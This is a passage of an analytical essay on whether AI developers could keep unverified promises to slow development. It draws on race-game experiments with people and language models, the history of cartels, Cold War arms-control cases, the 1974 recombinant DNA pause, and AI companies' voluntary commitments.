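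The lower rate of unsafe choices at the two higher risk levels is weak evidence that danger encourages restraint. The researchers added the group facing a 10 per cent risk later, and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent of those facing a 60 per cent risk. After the researchers adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the risk levels were no longer statistically significant.

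A rival's conduct was a better predictor of whether a player would choose unsafe development. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. An unsafe choice in the first round was also associated with more unsafe choices later. These comparisons were exploratory, and part of the association may arise because some pairs were more reckless than others from the start. In an analysis that gave each pair its own baseline, the estimated effect of the rival's last move shrank by more than half and was just short of statistical significance.

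The result in the paper's title is less certain. When both players had just chosen safely, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this was statistically significant only if the analysis also included the player's first choice. After a player had chosen unsafely, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe development.

The players could not send each other messages, so the study is a baseline rather than a test of assurances. After each round, both players saw exactly what the other had done, which real developers cannot do. Even with this perfect monitoring, most choices were unsafe. An assurance before the first round might have changed how the race began. This is worth testing because early choices were important. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding commitments and coordinated slowdowns to later versions of the study.

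### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game, with 60 sequences of play per model, and compared them with the human participants. The table gives the average share of unsafe choices in the first five rounds for six of the models. The share for the seventh, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between those of the other two Gemini models.

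| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average on this measure is close to the human average, but its sequences were different. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences into eleven common patterns. People's sequences covered all eleven, while more than half of GPT-5.4-nano's fitted none. GPT-5-nano varied little, with 95 per cent of its sequences in three mostly safe patterns. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did, whereas GPT-5-nano's choices depended most on the gap between the players.

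Researchers could make the same model behave more cautiously or more recklessly by changing one sentence about the executive running the company. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20 per cent of the time when it was in the lead and had no description of the executive. The figure was 6 per cent when the executive was described as cautious and 63 per cent when the executive was described as risk-taking.

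It is also unclear how well such models follow the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent. Larger models may do better, but a plausible series of moves doesn't prove that a model understood what it was playing for. The models could not exchange promises in this race either.

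### What a promise does to a language model

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested messages using 1,535 short scenarios, which they built from a catalogue of AI risks. Each scenario has the structure of a standard game. In one, the head of machine learning at NovaMind has to decide whether to delay a release to finish safety work, while a rival company, Chronos AI, faces the same decision. NovaMind does best if it rushes while Chronos waits, and worst if it waits while Chronos rushes, so the scenario is a prisoner's dilemma.

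Cobben and colleagues gave both roles to the same model and recorded how often the two choices produced the best joint outcome. Without messages, results varied widely among the 15 models.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% |
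| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% |

The high scores depended on both the story and the partner. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story and showed only the payoffs, Claude 4.5 Opus's cooperation rate in prisoner's dilemmas fell from 98 per cent to zero. Pairing Claude 4.5 Opus with other models instead of itself reduced mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by 44 percentage points, because many of the others defected.

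These scores are poor grounds for predicting what Anthropic, OpenAI or Google would do. A model loses nothing if its imaginary company goes bankrupt, and its answers reflect its training and the wording of the question, whereas the companies' decisions depend on money, staff and what their leaders believe about the danger. The scores would be more relevant if executives asked such models for strategic advice, since the advice might depend on which model they asked and how they described the problem.

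To test promises, Cobben and colleagues told six models that the other side had privately stated a non-binding intention to take the cooperative action. This message and the four other interventions they tried each increased the share of best joint outcomes across the whole set of games, by between 3 and 31 percentage points. The largest gain came from a trusted mediator who recommended what to do. The researchers wrote the messages, so the test shows how models respond to an assurance, not whether they would keep one of their own.

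Messages led to more crashes in Chicken, a game modelled on two drivers speeding towards each other. Each driver wants to go straight while the other swerves, but a crash is the worst outcome for both. Models often went straight when they were told that the other driver would swerve, and the share of games that ended in a crash rose from 6 to 26 per cent. The share rose to 38 per cent when the models were told that the other driver had signed a binding contract to swerve.

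Two AI developers would be playing Chicken if each thought that racing each other was worse than being left behind. Neither could then credibly threaten to race if the other cheated. In that case, an assurance of restraint can encourage the rival to race, because racing alone looks safer to the rival the more firmly it believes the assurance.

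## The record of cartels

In a cartel, rival firms promise each other restraint, agreeing to keep prices up or output down. Each member could earn more by secretly breaking the agreement, and no court will enforce it. The members have shareholders to satisfy and large sums at stake, unlike volunteers in a laboratory.

Many international cartels were legal before the Second World War. Their members generally assumed that the contracts they signed were lawful but unenforceable, according to *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), a survey of research on cartels. Members could talk openly and agree on penalties, but had to impose the penalties themselves.

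### Why secret cheating is a problem

In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), the economist George Stigler argued that a cartel's central problem is policing its own members. If a firm would profit from breaking an agreement, someone has to enforce it, mostly by detecting violations. Once the other members know about a price cut, they can match it, and the cut stops winning customers.

A firm can't win business with a discount unless it tells customers about it, and any of them might tell a rival. Suppose each customer has a 1 per cent chance of telling a rival. A firm that offers the discount to 100 customers has a 63 per cent chance of exposure (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and a firm that offers it to 1,000 is almost certain to be exposed.

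Even if customers say nothing, rivals notice when they lose business. Stigler calculated how much a cheat could gain before its rivals became suspicious. In one example with five sellers, customers return to their usual seller 95 per cent of the time. With 20 customers, a cheat can raise its sales by about 11 per cent at each rival's expense, or 46 per cent in total. With 400 customers, it can gain only about 8 per cent in total, because ordinary turnover is more predictable in a larger group.

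Stigler therefore expected collusion to work badly in construction, where each large building is unique, so rivals can't compare its sale with earlier ones. He expected it to work well against governments that open sealed bids in public, since every bidder can then see who undercut the agreed price. A cartel that detects cheating slowly has to keep its prices only a little above the competitive level, so that members gain little by cheating. For AI developers, the equivalent would be to promise only a modest slowdown.

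### How long cartels last and why they end

In the large samples that Levenstein and Suslow reviewed, the average cartel duration ranged from 3.7 to 10 years. The highest figure comes from Japanese export cartels that had their government's active support. Individual durations varied widely. Among 42 international cartels prosecuted in the 1990s, many lasted only a year, about twice as many lasted four to six years, and a few lasted much longer. A cartel in aluminium phosphide collapsed within a year because a major producer refused to raise its prices, while the De Beers diamond cartel lasted a century before its first breakdown.

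The surveyed studies also give reasons why cartels ended.

| Sample | Cheating or disagreement | Entry or substitutes | War, legal action and other outside events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 international cartels, 1819–1964 | 44% | 26% | 30% |
| 29 international cartels, 1819–1964 | 59% | 41% | Not listed |
| 54 international cartels, 1888–1984 | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| 71 international cartels, 1920–1939 | 24% | 16% | 61% |
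| 50 episodes from case studies of 19 industries | Cheating 6%, bargaining about 25% | Just over 33% | About 25% |

Some rows don't add up to 100 per cent because the study of 54 cartels counted several causes for some cartels, and some case studies gave no cause. The first four samples combine secret cheating with open quarrels over market shares. The case studies separate the two and attribute only three of the 50 endings to cheating.

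Most of these cartels had taken steps to prevent cheating. Levenstein and Suslow suggest that a successful cartel has to invest so much in its organisation that cheating becomes a secondary problem. So although the low figure seems to contradict Stigler, it is poor evidence that firms keep promises nobody checks.

War sometimes ended a cartel by removing the threat of punishment. The American company Dow Chemical had agreed to leave certain markets for bromine products to German producers. When war stopped the Germans from exporting, they could no longer retaliate, and Dow began selling in those markets.

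When demand or costs change, cartel members have to agree on new prices and shares, and bargaining problems can arise even between honest firms. AI developers could face the same difficulty. A promise to slow AI development would need similar revision if, for example, a new training method produced the same capabilities with half the computing power. A public statement provides no way to decide what the promise would then require.

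Entry threatens a cartel because high prices attract firms that never joined the agreement, and the threat grows over time as these outsiders respond. A slowdown by the leading AI developers would likewise give others a chance to catch up. Marshall, Marx and Samkharadze (2025) model cartels that try to drive outsiders from the market, and find support for their predictions in European cases. Developers that had promised to go slowly could hardly outpace an outsider without breaking that promise.

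### The railway cartel

In the 1880s, the Joint Executive Committee set rates for carrying grain by rail from Chicago to the East Coast. The cartel was legal, but it was the least stable in Levenstein and Suslow's case studies. They count three episodes of cooperation, which lasted 1.7 years on average. Grain brokers learned to store their grain in Chicago and wait for the next price war.

Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly figures from 1880 to 1886 to test whether the railways switched between cooperation and competition. Rates might also have moved because of ordinary changes in demand and costs. To separate these explanations, Porter needed one variable that affected demand but not the railways' pricing behaviour, and another that affected their pricing behaviour but not demand.

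Ships on the Great Lakes also carried grain, so demand for rail transport fell when the lakes were free of ice. A price war, by contrast, changed the railways' rates but not how much grain shippers would send at a given rate. In one version of the analysis, Porter dated the price wars from newspaper reports. He rejected the hypothesis that the railways did not switch between cooperation and price wars.

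This shows that cooperation broke down repeatedly, but not that anyone cheated. The data contain official prices, which would not reflect secret discounts, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. In Green and Porter's model, honest members start price wars when weak demand looks like cheating. *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* (Ellison, 1994) re-examined the evidence and found some support for that account.

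Other researchers emphasise different causes. *Cartel stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886* links cuts in the official rate to the approaching opening of the lakes, unexpected changes in demand and the entry of new firms. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, extend Porter's model to include the market's expectations about grain transport rates and New York inventories, and the errors in them. Economists still disagree about why the price wars began, despite having hundreds of weekly observations, and AI developers would have far fewer from which to interpret a rival's behaviour.

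*The JEC Revisited* offers debt as an explanation. The railways were heavily in debt, whereas the members of a parcel cartel in the same period were all creditors, and their agreement had no breakdowns. Two cartels are too few to settle the matter, but Levenstein and Suslow later found that international cartels were also more likely to break up when members were financially weak. Market interest rates had little effect. In the terms used earlier, a firm short of money has a low discount factor because it needs revenue now. An AI developer that must soon raise more capital may therefore be a less reliable partner than a rich one, even if its leaders are equally sincere.

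### The Sugar Institute

In the late 1920s and early 1930s, the Sugar Institute, a trade association of American sugar refiners, enforced a code of rules designed to make price cuts easier to see. It never fixed prices, production quotas or market shares, according to Genesove and Mullin in *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange*. The refiners were in effect promising to compete openly, expecting that visible price cuts would be less tempting.

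Levenstein and Suslow, drawing on a 2001 paper by Genesove and Mullin, describe how the refiners used weekly meetings to settle questions that the original agreement had left vague. When members found ways to cheat that the rules did not cover, the institute added new rules. A refiner accused of cheating could defend itself with facts or arguments.

Outside the South, the refiners either ignored a violation or matched it, without abandoning the whole agreement. Under a grim trigger, by contrast, a single known breach ends cooperation for good. Matching a discount took away its advantage, and because a suspicion could be investigated, it didn't have to start a price war.

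Cartels outside the sugar industry were also lenient. Bernheim and Madsen (2017), in *Price Cutting and Business Stealing in Imperfect Cartels*, report that apparently deliberate cheating occurs in cartels and often goes unpunished even when other members detect it. Standard models of repeated dealings don't explain this.

*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, a statistical study of international cartels, found that those that retaliated against perceived cheating were more likely to break up, while those with a plan for compensating members when demand changed were less likely to. Retaliation may not have caused the breakups, since a failing cartel has more cheating to punish. But the result gives AI developers little reason to think that threatening to race would be enough to hold an agreement together.

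### Monitoring that cartels build for themselves

The members of durable cartels usually do more than trust each other. In the 1990s, the producers of citric acid, a food additive, shared monthly sales figures. At the end of the year, a company that had sold more than its quota had to buy citric acid from one that had sold less. Punishing a cheat by racing also hurts the punisher, but these purchases compensated the company that had lost sales.

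Members of several European cartels sent their sales figures to Fides, a Swiss company that returned the totals. Each member could subtract its own sales to see how the rest were doing, without learning any one rival's figures. Other cartels sold everything through a joint agency, so members could not offer secret discounts. Cartels in seven of the 19 industries in Levenstein and Suslow's case studies used joint agencies, and most of those seven were among the more successful.

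Cartels often learned such methods from failure. Swedish brewers negotiated for a decade with little success before forming a cartel in 1894 with better means of control. A second cartel, formed in 1906 with a stronger trade association, lasted 50 years.

Most lasting cartels in these case studies were therefore non-binding agreements with private verification. The closest equivalent among AI developers would be regular reports on computing power to an outside accountant, rather than a public promise to be careful.

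The evidence that monitoring made these cartels last is weaker. Levenstein and Suslow call the link between elaborate monitoring and stability a hypothesis that nobody has formally tested. In one sample of American prosecutions, investigators recorded policing, fines or audits in only 4 per cent of cases, though illegal cartels have good reason to hide such arrangements. Monitoring can also fail. One company in the cartel for lysine, an animal feed additive, instructed staff in an internal memo to hide 1,000 tons in its Thai business.

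Firms can collude without sharing extensive information, according to research co-written by Alexander Wolitzky and described in *Study offers new view of how cartels work* (Dizikes, 2018). A developer might therefore be able to show that it is keeping a promise without disclosing all the details of its work.

### Which cartels come to light

Researchers can study only the cartels they know about. Stigler warned that published cases overstate the role of price-cutting, because a cartel that avoids it is less likely to attract attention. Prosecutors also miss cartels that hide well. The American Economic Association describes the lysine cartel as one of the best understood because an executive who became an informant secretly recorded its meetings. Without the informant, researchers might never have learned about its successes and failures.

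Other biases make cartels look more durable than they are. Attempts that fail immediately leave few documents, and historians prefer to write about industries with long histories. The average duration in the case studies is 14 years, well above any average from the larger samples, although the median is only six. Some cartels also continued formally after they stopped affecting prices.

The finding about monitoring is also biased, because a cartel that exchanges monthly figures leaves evidence, while a quiet understanding between two executives may leave none. Levenstein and Suslow suggest that industries with very few firms may not need an explicit agreement. There are few leading AI developers, so the record doesn't rule out that they could restrain themselves without one. But firms that keep prices high without an agreement can usually see each other's prices, and AI developers can't see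 each other's training runs.

### How far the comparison holds

Sales are frequent and easy to count, while large training runs are few. If a developer carried out three forbidden runs, each with a 10 per cent chance of discovery, it would have a 27 per cent chance of being discovered at least once. Each run would need about a 28 per cent chance of discovery to match the 63 per cent risk faced by the price-cutter with 100 customers. A large run involves many staff and suppliers who might talk, but a developer can build a lead in secret without taking business from anyone. A price-cutter gains only by taking customers from rivals, who may notice the loss.

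American makers of electrical equipment faced a similar difficulty in the 1950s. Customers ordered switchgear often and in small quantities, so the companies took turns winning contracts, using a formula that changed the winner every two weeks. A single order for a turbine generator could provide a year's sales, so no simple rotation worked and the companies had to keep talking to each other. Training runs are more like turbine orders, because they are few and large.

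Cartel members also see the benefits of restraint in their profits, which makes their promises easier to keep than those of AI developers. Developers that slow down may lose revenue straight away, and their main reward is a lower chance of a disaster that might not have happened anyway. But competition law made the task harder for many cartels by forcing them to hide and avoid the most effective forms of monitoring. Whether AI developers could lawfully use those methods is a separate question.

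The greatest difference is that a price cut is easier to reverse than a lead in AI. A citric acid producer could compensate the others for its extra sales. An AI developer that secretly trained a stronger model could restore equality by giving the model to its rivals, but then every developer would be ahead of the agreed pace.

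## Unverified restraint among states and scientists

Governments that promise each other restraint in weapons research resemble AI developers more closely than cartels do, because a country that tests a new weapon keeps what it has learned. Governments have made such promises both with and without treaties, and their ability to see what the other side was doing has varied widely.

### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

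On 31 March 1958 the Soviet government announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. McDonnell points out in *Working with the Adversary* (2023) that Soviet scientists had just finished a series of tests and the Americans were about to begin one. President Eisenhower went ahead with the American series and enlarged it to collect as much data as possible before any pause. In August he offered to suspend testing for a year from 31 October. The Soviet Union then carried out 17 tests in September and October, and two more in the first days of November. AI developers would have the same reason to rush if they announced a slowdown months ahead.

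The moratorium rested on parallel statements, with no treaty. Eisenhower had offered to suspend testing on condition that the Soviet Union did not resume it, so the Soviet tests in November released him from the offer. He said so in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), but added that the United States would continue its suspension "for the time being". The Soviet tests then stopped. A grim trigger strategy, which permanently ends cooperation after one defection, would have ended the moratorium in its first week.

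Eisenhower soon weakened the American promise. In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), he declared that the United States was free to test again and promised only to announce any resumption first. The United States therefore refrained from testing for the last 20 months of the pause without having promised to. The Soviet government had said in August 1959 that it would not test as long as the United States and Britain did not. A test would have disrupted the talks in Geneva on a permanent ban and angered a public frightened of radioactive fallout. These consequences probably restrained both governments more than their statements did.

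Each side's ability to detect a test depended on where the bomb exploded. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that a 1958 conference of experts in Geneva concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The two sides never agreed on who would staff the posts. Time's *The Atom Nuclear Tests Stop* reported that the Western pledge depended on the Soviet Union setting off no explosions that Western monitors could detect.

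In January 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser told him that new data put the threshold for detecting underground tests at about 20 kilotons, meaning that a bomb as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima could have gone off underground unnoticed. Burr and Montford write that the data were mistaken, but they hardened American demands for inspections, which the Soviet government resisted. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. Verifying compliance would also have revealed capability, and AI developers face the same difficulty.

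In July 1961, a panel of scientists told President Kennedy that it did not know whether the Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons in secret. In its report, published by the Office of the Historian as *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing*, the panel estimated that three to four years of extensive secret testing could give the Soviet Union the technological lead, whereas the United States would keep its lead for some time if neither side tested. The Soviet Union therefore had more to gain by cheating, but the gain would take years. The first known Soviet underground test came in October 1961, after the testing moratorium had ended, so the suspicion of secret explosions was probably unfounded.

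#### Experiments that did not count as tests

The United States was meanwhile running its own experiments that outsiders couldn't detect. In 1959 designers at the Los Alamos laboratory found that some weapons might produce a nuclear explosion if an accident set off their conventional explosives. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) describes 35 underground experiments that the laboratory ran to investigate this risk, starting in January 1960. Each used too little uranium or plutonium for a real nuclear blast, and the largest released nuclear energy equal to 0.4 pounds of explosive. The government decided that these were not weapon tests and did not announce them.

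The work led to a safer version of an existing bomb. A bomb of the new design later fell from a crashing aircraft in Spain, and its conventional explosive detonated without a nuclear explosion. Thorn and Westervelt say that a nuclear explosion would have been more than a thousand times as likely with the old design. But the experiments also restored some of the capability the laboratory would need to resume full testing. The first experiments were limited to one pound of explosive, and in August 1961 Kennedy authorised up to one ton, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Minutes of the 490th Meeting of the National Security Council*.

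Anthropic's 14-day rule on internal use contains a similar exemption for safety research. The Los Alamos experiments suggest that a developer could use such an exemption honestly, for important work, and still preserve or extend the abilities the rule is supposed to restrain.

#### How the moratorium ended

By the summer of 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin's status, both governments were preparing to abandon the moratorium. Khrushchev decided in July to resume testing, and only the weapon designer Andrei Sakharov objected openly, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. On 8 August Kennedy told the National Security Council that the United States should clearly resume testing fairly soon, though one adviser recommended waiting until 1962 because of the United Nations General Assembly. The Soviet Union announced its decision on 30 August, according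 to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, and began testing on 1 September.

In a presidential address published by the White House as *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), Kennedy accused the Soviet government of secretly preparing to test for many months while the West negotiated in good faith. Time's *The Atom* reported that most military experts and scientists thought the preparations had taken at least a year. That is hard to reconcile with a decision in July to test, unless Soviet designers had been preparing without an order, as they may well have been. A promise not to test did not forbid either side to prepare, and Eisenhower had said publicly that American weapons research would continue.

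Preparation mattered because the Americans could detect a Soviet test faster than they could respond to it. They resumed underground tests in mid-September, but Kennedy did not expect to be ready to test in the atmosphere until late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet resumption. The Soviet Union had carried out more than 40 tests by then. Kennedy ruled out another uninspected moratorium, partly because he thought it impossible to keep leading scientists working on an experiment that might never happen. Los Alamos had lost much of its testing expertise to other work in less than a year. An AI developer that paused and let its training team disperse could likewise discover a rival's breach at once and still need months to respond.

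France, which had not joined the moratorium, exploded four bombs in the Sahara between February 1960 and April 1961. The Soviet government cited these tests among its reasons for resuming its own. France was too far behind to threaten the superpowers' position, so its tests look more like an excuse than the main cause. An AI developer that wanted to abandon a slowdown could similarly point to a minor laboratory that had never agreed to it.

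The moratorium is a good precedent for AI because close rivals refrained from testing for almost three years on little more than conditional statements. But it collapsed even though atmospheric tests leave radioactive traces that other countries can collect. AI training runs leave no comparable traces.

### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991 and 1992

Thirty years later, the same two powers made much deeper cuts with even less ability to check them. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield. It would also remove nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and cut its stock of nuclear gravity bombs by about two-thirds. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev largely matched the pledge eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin renewed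 it for Russia in 1992.

In *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, Sokov and Potter credit the initiatives with removing at least 25,000 tactical weapons from the US and Soviet arsenals, most of which the two countries have dismantled. They judge that no treaty has achieved deeper reductions. Gorbachev had also proposed negotiating a binding treaty with verification, but the United States was not prepared to do so, and the Soviet Union soon broke up.

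Neither side had much to gain by cheating, because both were promising to give up weapons that had become a liability. The Soviet military was already pulling its own out of most of the outlying republics, and an opposition group in Azerbaijan had tried to seize some. Bush's government worried about who would control those weapons if the Soviet Union collapsed. The end of the Cold War also left the United States with less need for nuclear weapons overseas.

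The promises were quick to make but vague. The United States took "central storage" to mean sites far from the bases where the missiles and aircraft were. Russia took it to mean any site run by the defence ministry department responsible for nuclear weapons, even one on a naval base. The presidents also announced cuts as shares of arsenals whose size they did not disclose. Russia later claimed a 75 per cent reduction, which would leave 5,500 weapons if the Soviet Union had started with 22,000 (close to an unofficial estimate), but 3,750 if it had started with 15,000. An AI developer's promise to halve the growth of its training budget would be just as hard to interpret if the budget were secret.

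The United States completed its cuts in 2003, five years later than planned. In 2004 Russia said it had almost finished, then declared six months later that it no longer considered itself bound. Sokov and Potter think it probably completed the reductions anyway, two or three years afterwards. In 2018 the Russian foreign ministry called the initiatives "fully relevant" again. Russia's statements changed with its relations with the West, while its weapons stocks apparently kept falling.

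Russia can also put nuclear warheads on some of its newer conventional missiles, and some of the bases that have these missiles also have nuclear storage sites. Outsiders therefore can't be certain exactly how large the reductions were or whether they will last.

The initiatives give an AI developer a reason to go first. Bush acted without a negotiated text, and Gorbachev, who shared his worries, followed within days. The analogy is weakest on temptation, because both presidents wanted to be rid of the weapons, whereas a developer's most capable model is usually the one it most wants to keep improving. A mutual promise to retire a product that had become dangerous and unprofitable would be a closer match than a promise to slow the next training run.

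### The pause in recombinant DNA research, 1974 and 1975

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments. Researchers had recently learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. The letter asked scientists not to give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make new toxins, and not to insert DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours. It did not ask them to postpone most other work with the technique, though it urged caution about animal DNA.

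The signatories included some of the people best placed to do the experiments. Berg had already put off a plan to insert DNA from a tumour virus into bacteria that live in the human gut. This made the appeal more credible, because the leaders of the field were giving up their own work as well as asking others to wait.

The scientists had no inspectors, but their field was small and most of them shared materials, students and results. Stanley Cohen, whose laboratory supplied a ring of DNA that many groups used to carry genes into bacteria, asked recipients to accept limits on its use. Government funders could also withhold grants. In October 1974 the US National Institutes of Health, the country's main funder of biomedical research, set up a committee to advise on the risks.

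Academic scientists also had little reason to cheat in secret, because they gain mainly by publishing a discovery first, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the violation. This is the most important difference from AI, where a developer can profit from a model it never reveals.

The pause appears to have held until February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the postponed work could go ahead with precautions matched to its risk, but that researchers should still defer the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned this approach into guidelines for the research it funded. The requested pause had lasted only seven months and covered a narrow range of work, and scientists could expect a decision at the end of it.

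There was little commercial interest during the pause. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, but the first company built around it, Genentech, was founded only in 1976. Competition soon tested the rules that replaced the pause. In 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, one of several racing to clone an insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. The researchers said they destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The journal *Science* reported the episode later that year.

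AI developers also depend on a small number of experts who know one another, and on a few suppliers of money and chips that could attach conditions, as Cohen did. Some of those experts want restraint, including the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. But these employees work for companies that may not want it, whereas Berg and his colleagues could largely decide for themselves what their laboratories did.

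### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The promise is binding in international law, but the treaty provides no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's principal sponsors, had a veto.

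The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because its nuclear arsenal left it with little need for them. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but expanded its programme. It created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that appeared to be civilian. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on weapons based on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

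Rivals struggled to detect this because the same equipment can grow bacteria for weapons or vaccines. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but outside experts disagreed for years about the cause. Clearer evidence came only when the Biopreparat scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989. Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered an end to it. The US government still accuses Russia of maintaining an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

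Several thousand people must have known enough to expose the programme, yet it stayed largely hidden for more than 15 years after the treaty opened for signature. A large workforce therefore doesn't guarantee a leak. But a police state can keep secrets much more easily because it can imprison those who talk. AI companies lack that power, and their employees can resign, speak to journalists or join a competitor.

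The lack of inspections also hurt the honest side. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had believed the United States was running a secret programme until he visited former American weapons sites in December 1991. The United States had destroyed its stocks two decades earlier, but this did little to reassure Soviet scientists who assumed the destruction was a deception. A developer that really had slowed down could face the same disbelief, and a rival might race to keep pace with a secret programme that did not exist.

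Unverified restraint failed worst in this case, which is also the most similar of the four to AI in what rivals can see. An ordinary laboratory can hide forbidden work much as an ordinary data centre can.

### Legal force and visibility

The Soviet Union breached a binding treaty, while governments kept most of what they promised in the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, which carried no legal obligation and which nobody could fully check. Legal force was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for restraint. But the temptation to break the commitment also differed between the two cases, so comparing them can't show how much difference legal force makes on its own.

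The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a better comparison. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, under water or in space, where they could detect explosions from afar. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty was binding and had no inspectors, but a breach of it would have been obvious. All three countries stopped testing in the atmosphere for good, and the visibility of breaches seems to be a large part of the reason. The treaty was also easier to keep because weapon designers could still legally test underground, and the three countries went on to conduct hundreds of underground tests.

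Comparing this treaty with the earlier moratorium gives some idea of what legal force adds, since both involved the same three countries and covered tests in the atmosphere. One practical difference is that the treaty requires a country to give the others three months' notice before leaving, whereas the Soviet government gave two days' warning before resuming tests in 1961. Eisenhower had promised to announce any resumption but had not specified how far ahead. AI developers could put a notice period into a voluntary assurance, but a developer willing to break the assurance might ignore that too.

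When a departure is visible, others can respond to it, and legal force may make leaving openly slower or more embarrassing. Neither visibility nor legal force removes the temptation to cheat, which the table lists alongside the other conditions.

| Case | What rivals could see | Temptation to cheat | Parties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium | Tests in the atmosphere, but not small ones underground | Moderate at first, then high | Three, with France outside | Held for almost three years, then ended openly |
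| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives | Little | Low | Two | Deep cuts, of uncertain size |
| Recombinant DNA pause | Most work that scientists published | Low | A small research community | Appears to have held for seven months, then gave way to funders' rules |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Very little | High for the Soviet Union, low for the United States | Dozens at first, now more than 180 | A large secret breach that lasted for years |

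In these few cases, restraint lasted where no party much wanted the forbidden thing and failed where at least one wanted it badly. How easily others could see cheating predicts the outcome less well. McDonnell, who studied the moratorium and two other Cold War cases, concludes that rival powers cooperate on nuclear risks more successfully when they are not worried about relative gains, look far ahead and can't easily hide cheating. The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives did well even though cheating could easily have been hidden. AI developers competing for the lead would struggle to meet even the first condition, because they are competing for a relative gain.

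Four cases can show that an outcome is possible, but not how often it happens. These cases are famous, and three involve the same two superpowers, so they are not independent. The judgements about temptation also rely partly on hindsight, since it is easy to say that a government had little reason to cheat once it appears to have kept its word. As with cartels, the known cases leave out quiet understandings and undiscovered breaches. In 1978, before the Sverdlovsk accident and the defections, the Biological Weapons Convention would have looked like a success.

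## Public pledges and conditional clauses of AI companies, 2018 to 2026

AI companies have published safety promises since at least 2018, and outsiders can compare some of them with what the companies did next. Most of these promises concern safeguards rather than the speed of development. A few make one company's precautions depend on those of its rivals. These are the closest that company policies come to an assurance between developers.

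### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the US government. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which would let a thief run the model.

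The commitments carried no penalties, and the government created no way to monitor them. The July text applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and the other leading models of the time, and the September text applied only to models more powerful than the company's own best model.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They searched what each of the 16 companies had itself published by the end of 2024, and gave a point only if they found enough evidence there. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and question, agreed on 76 per cent of them, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

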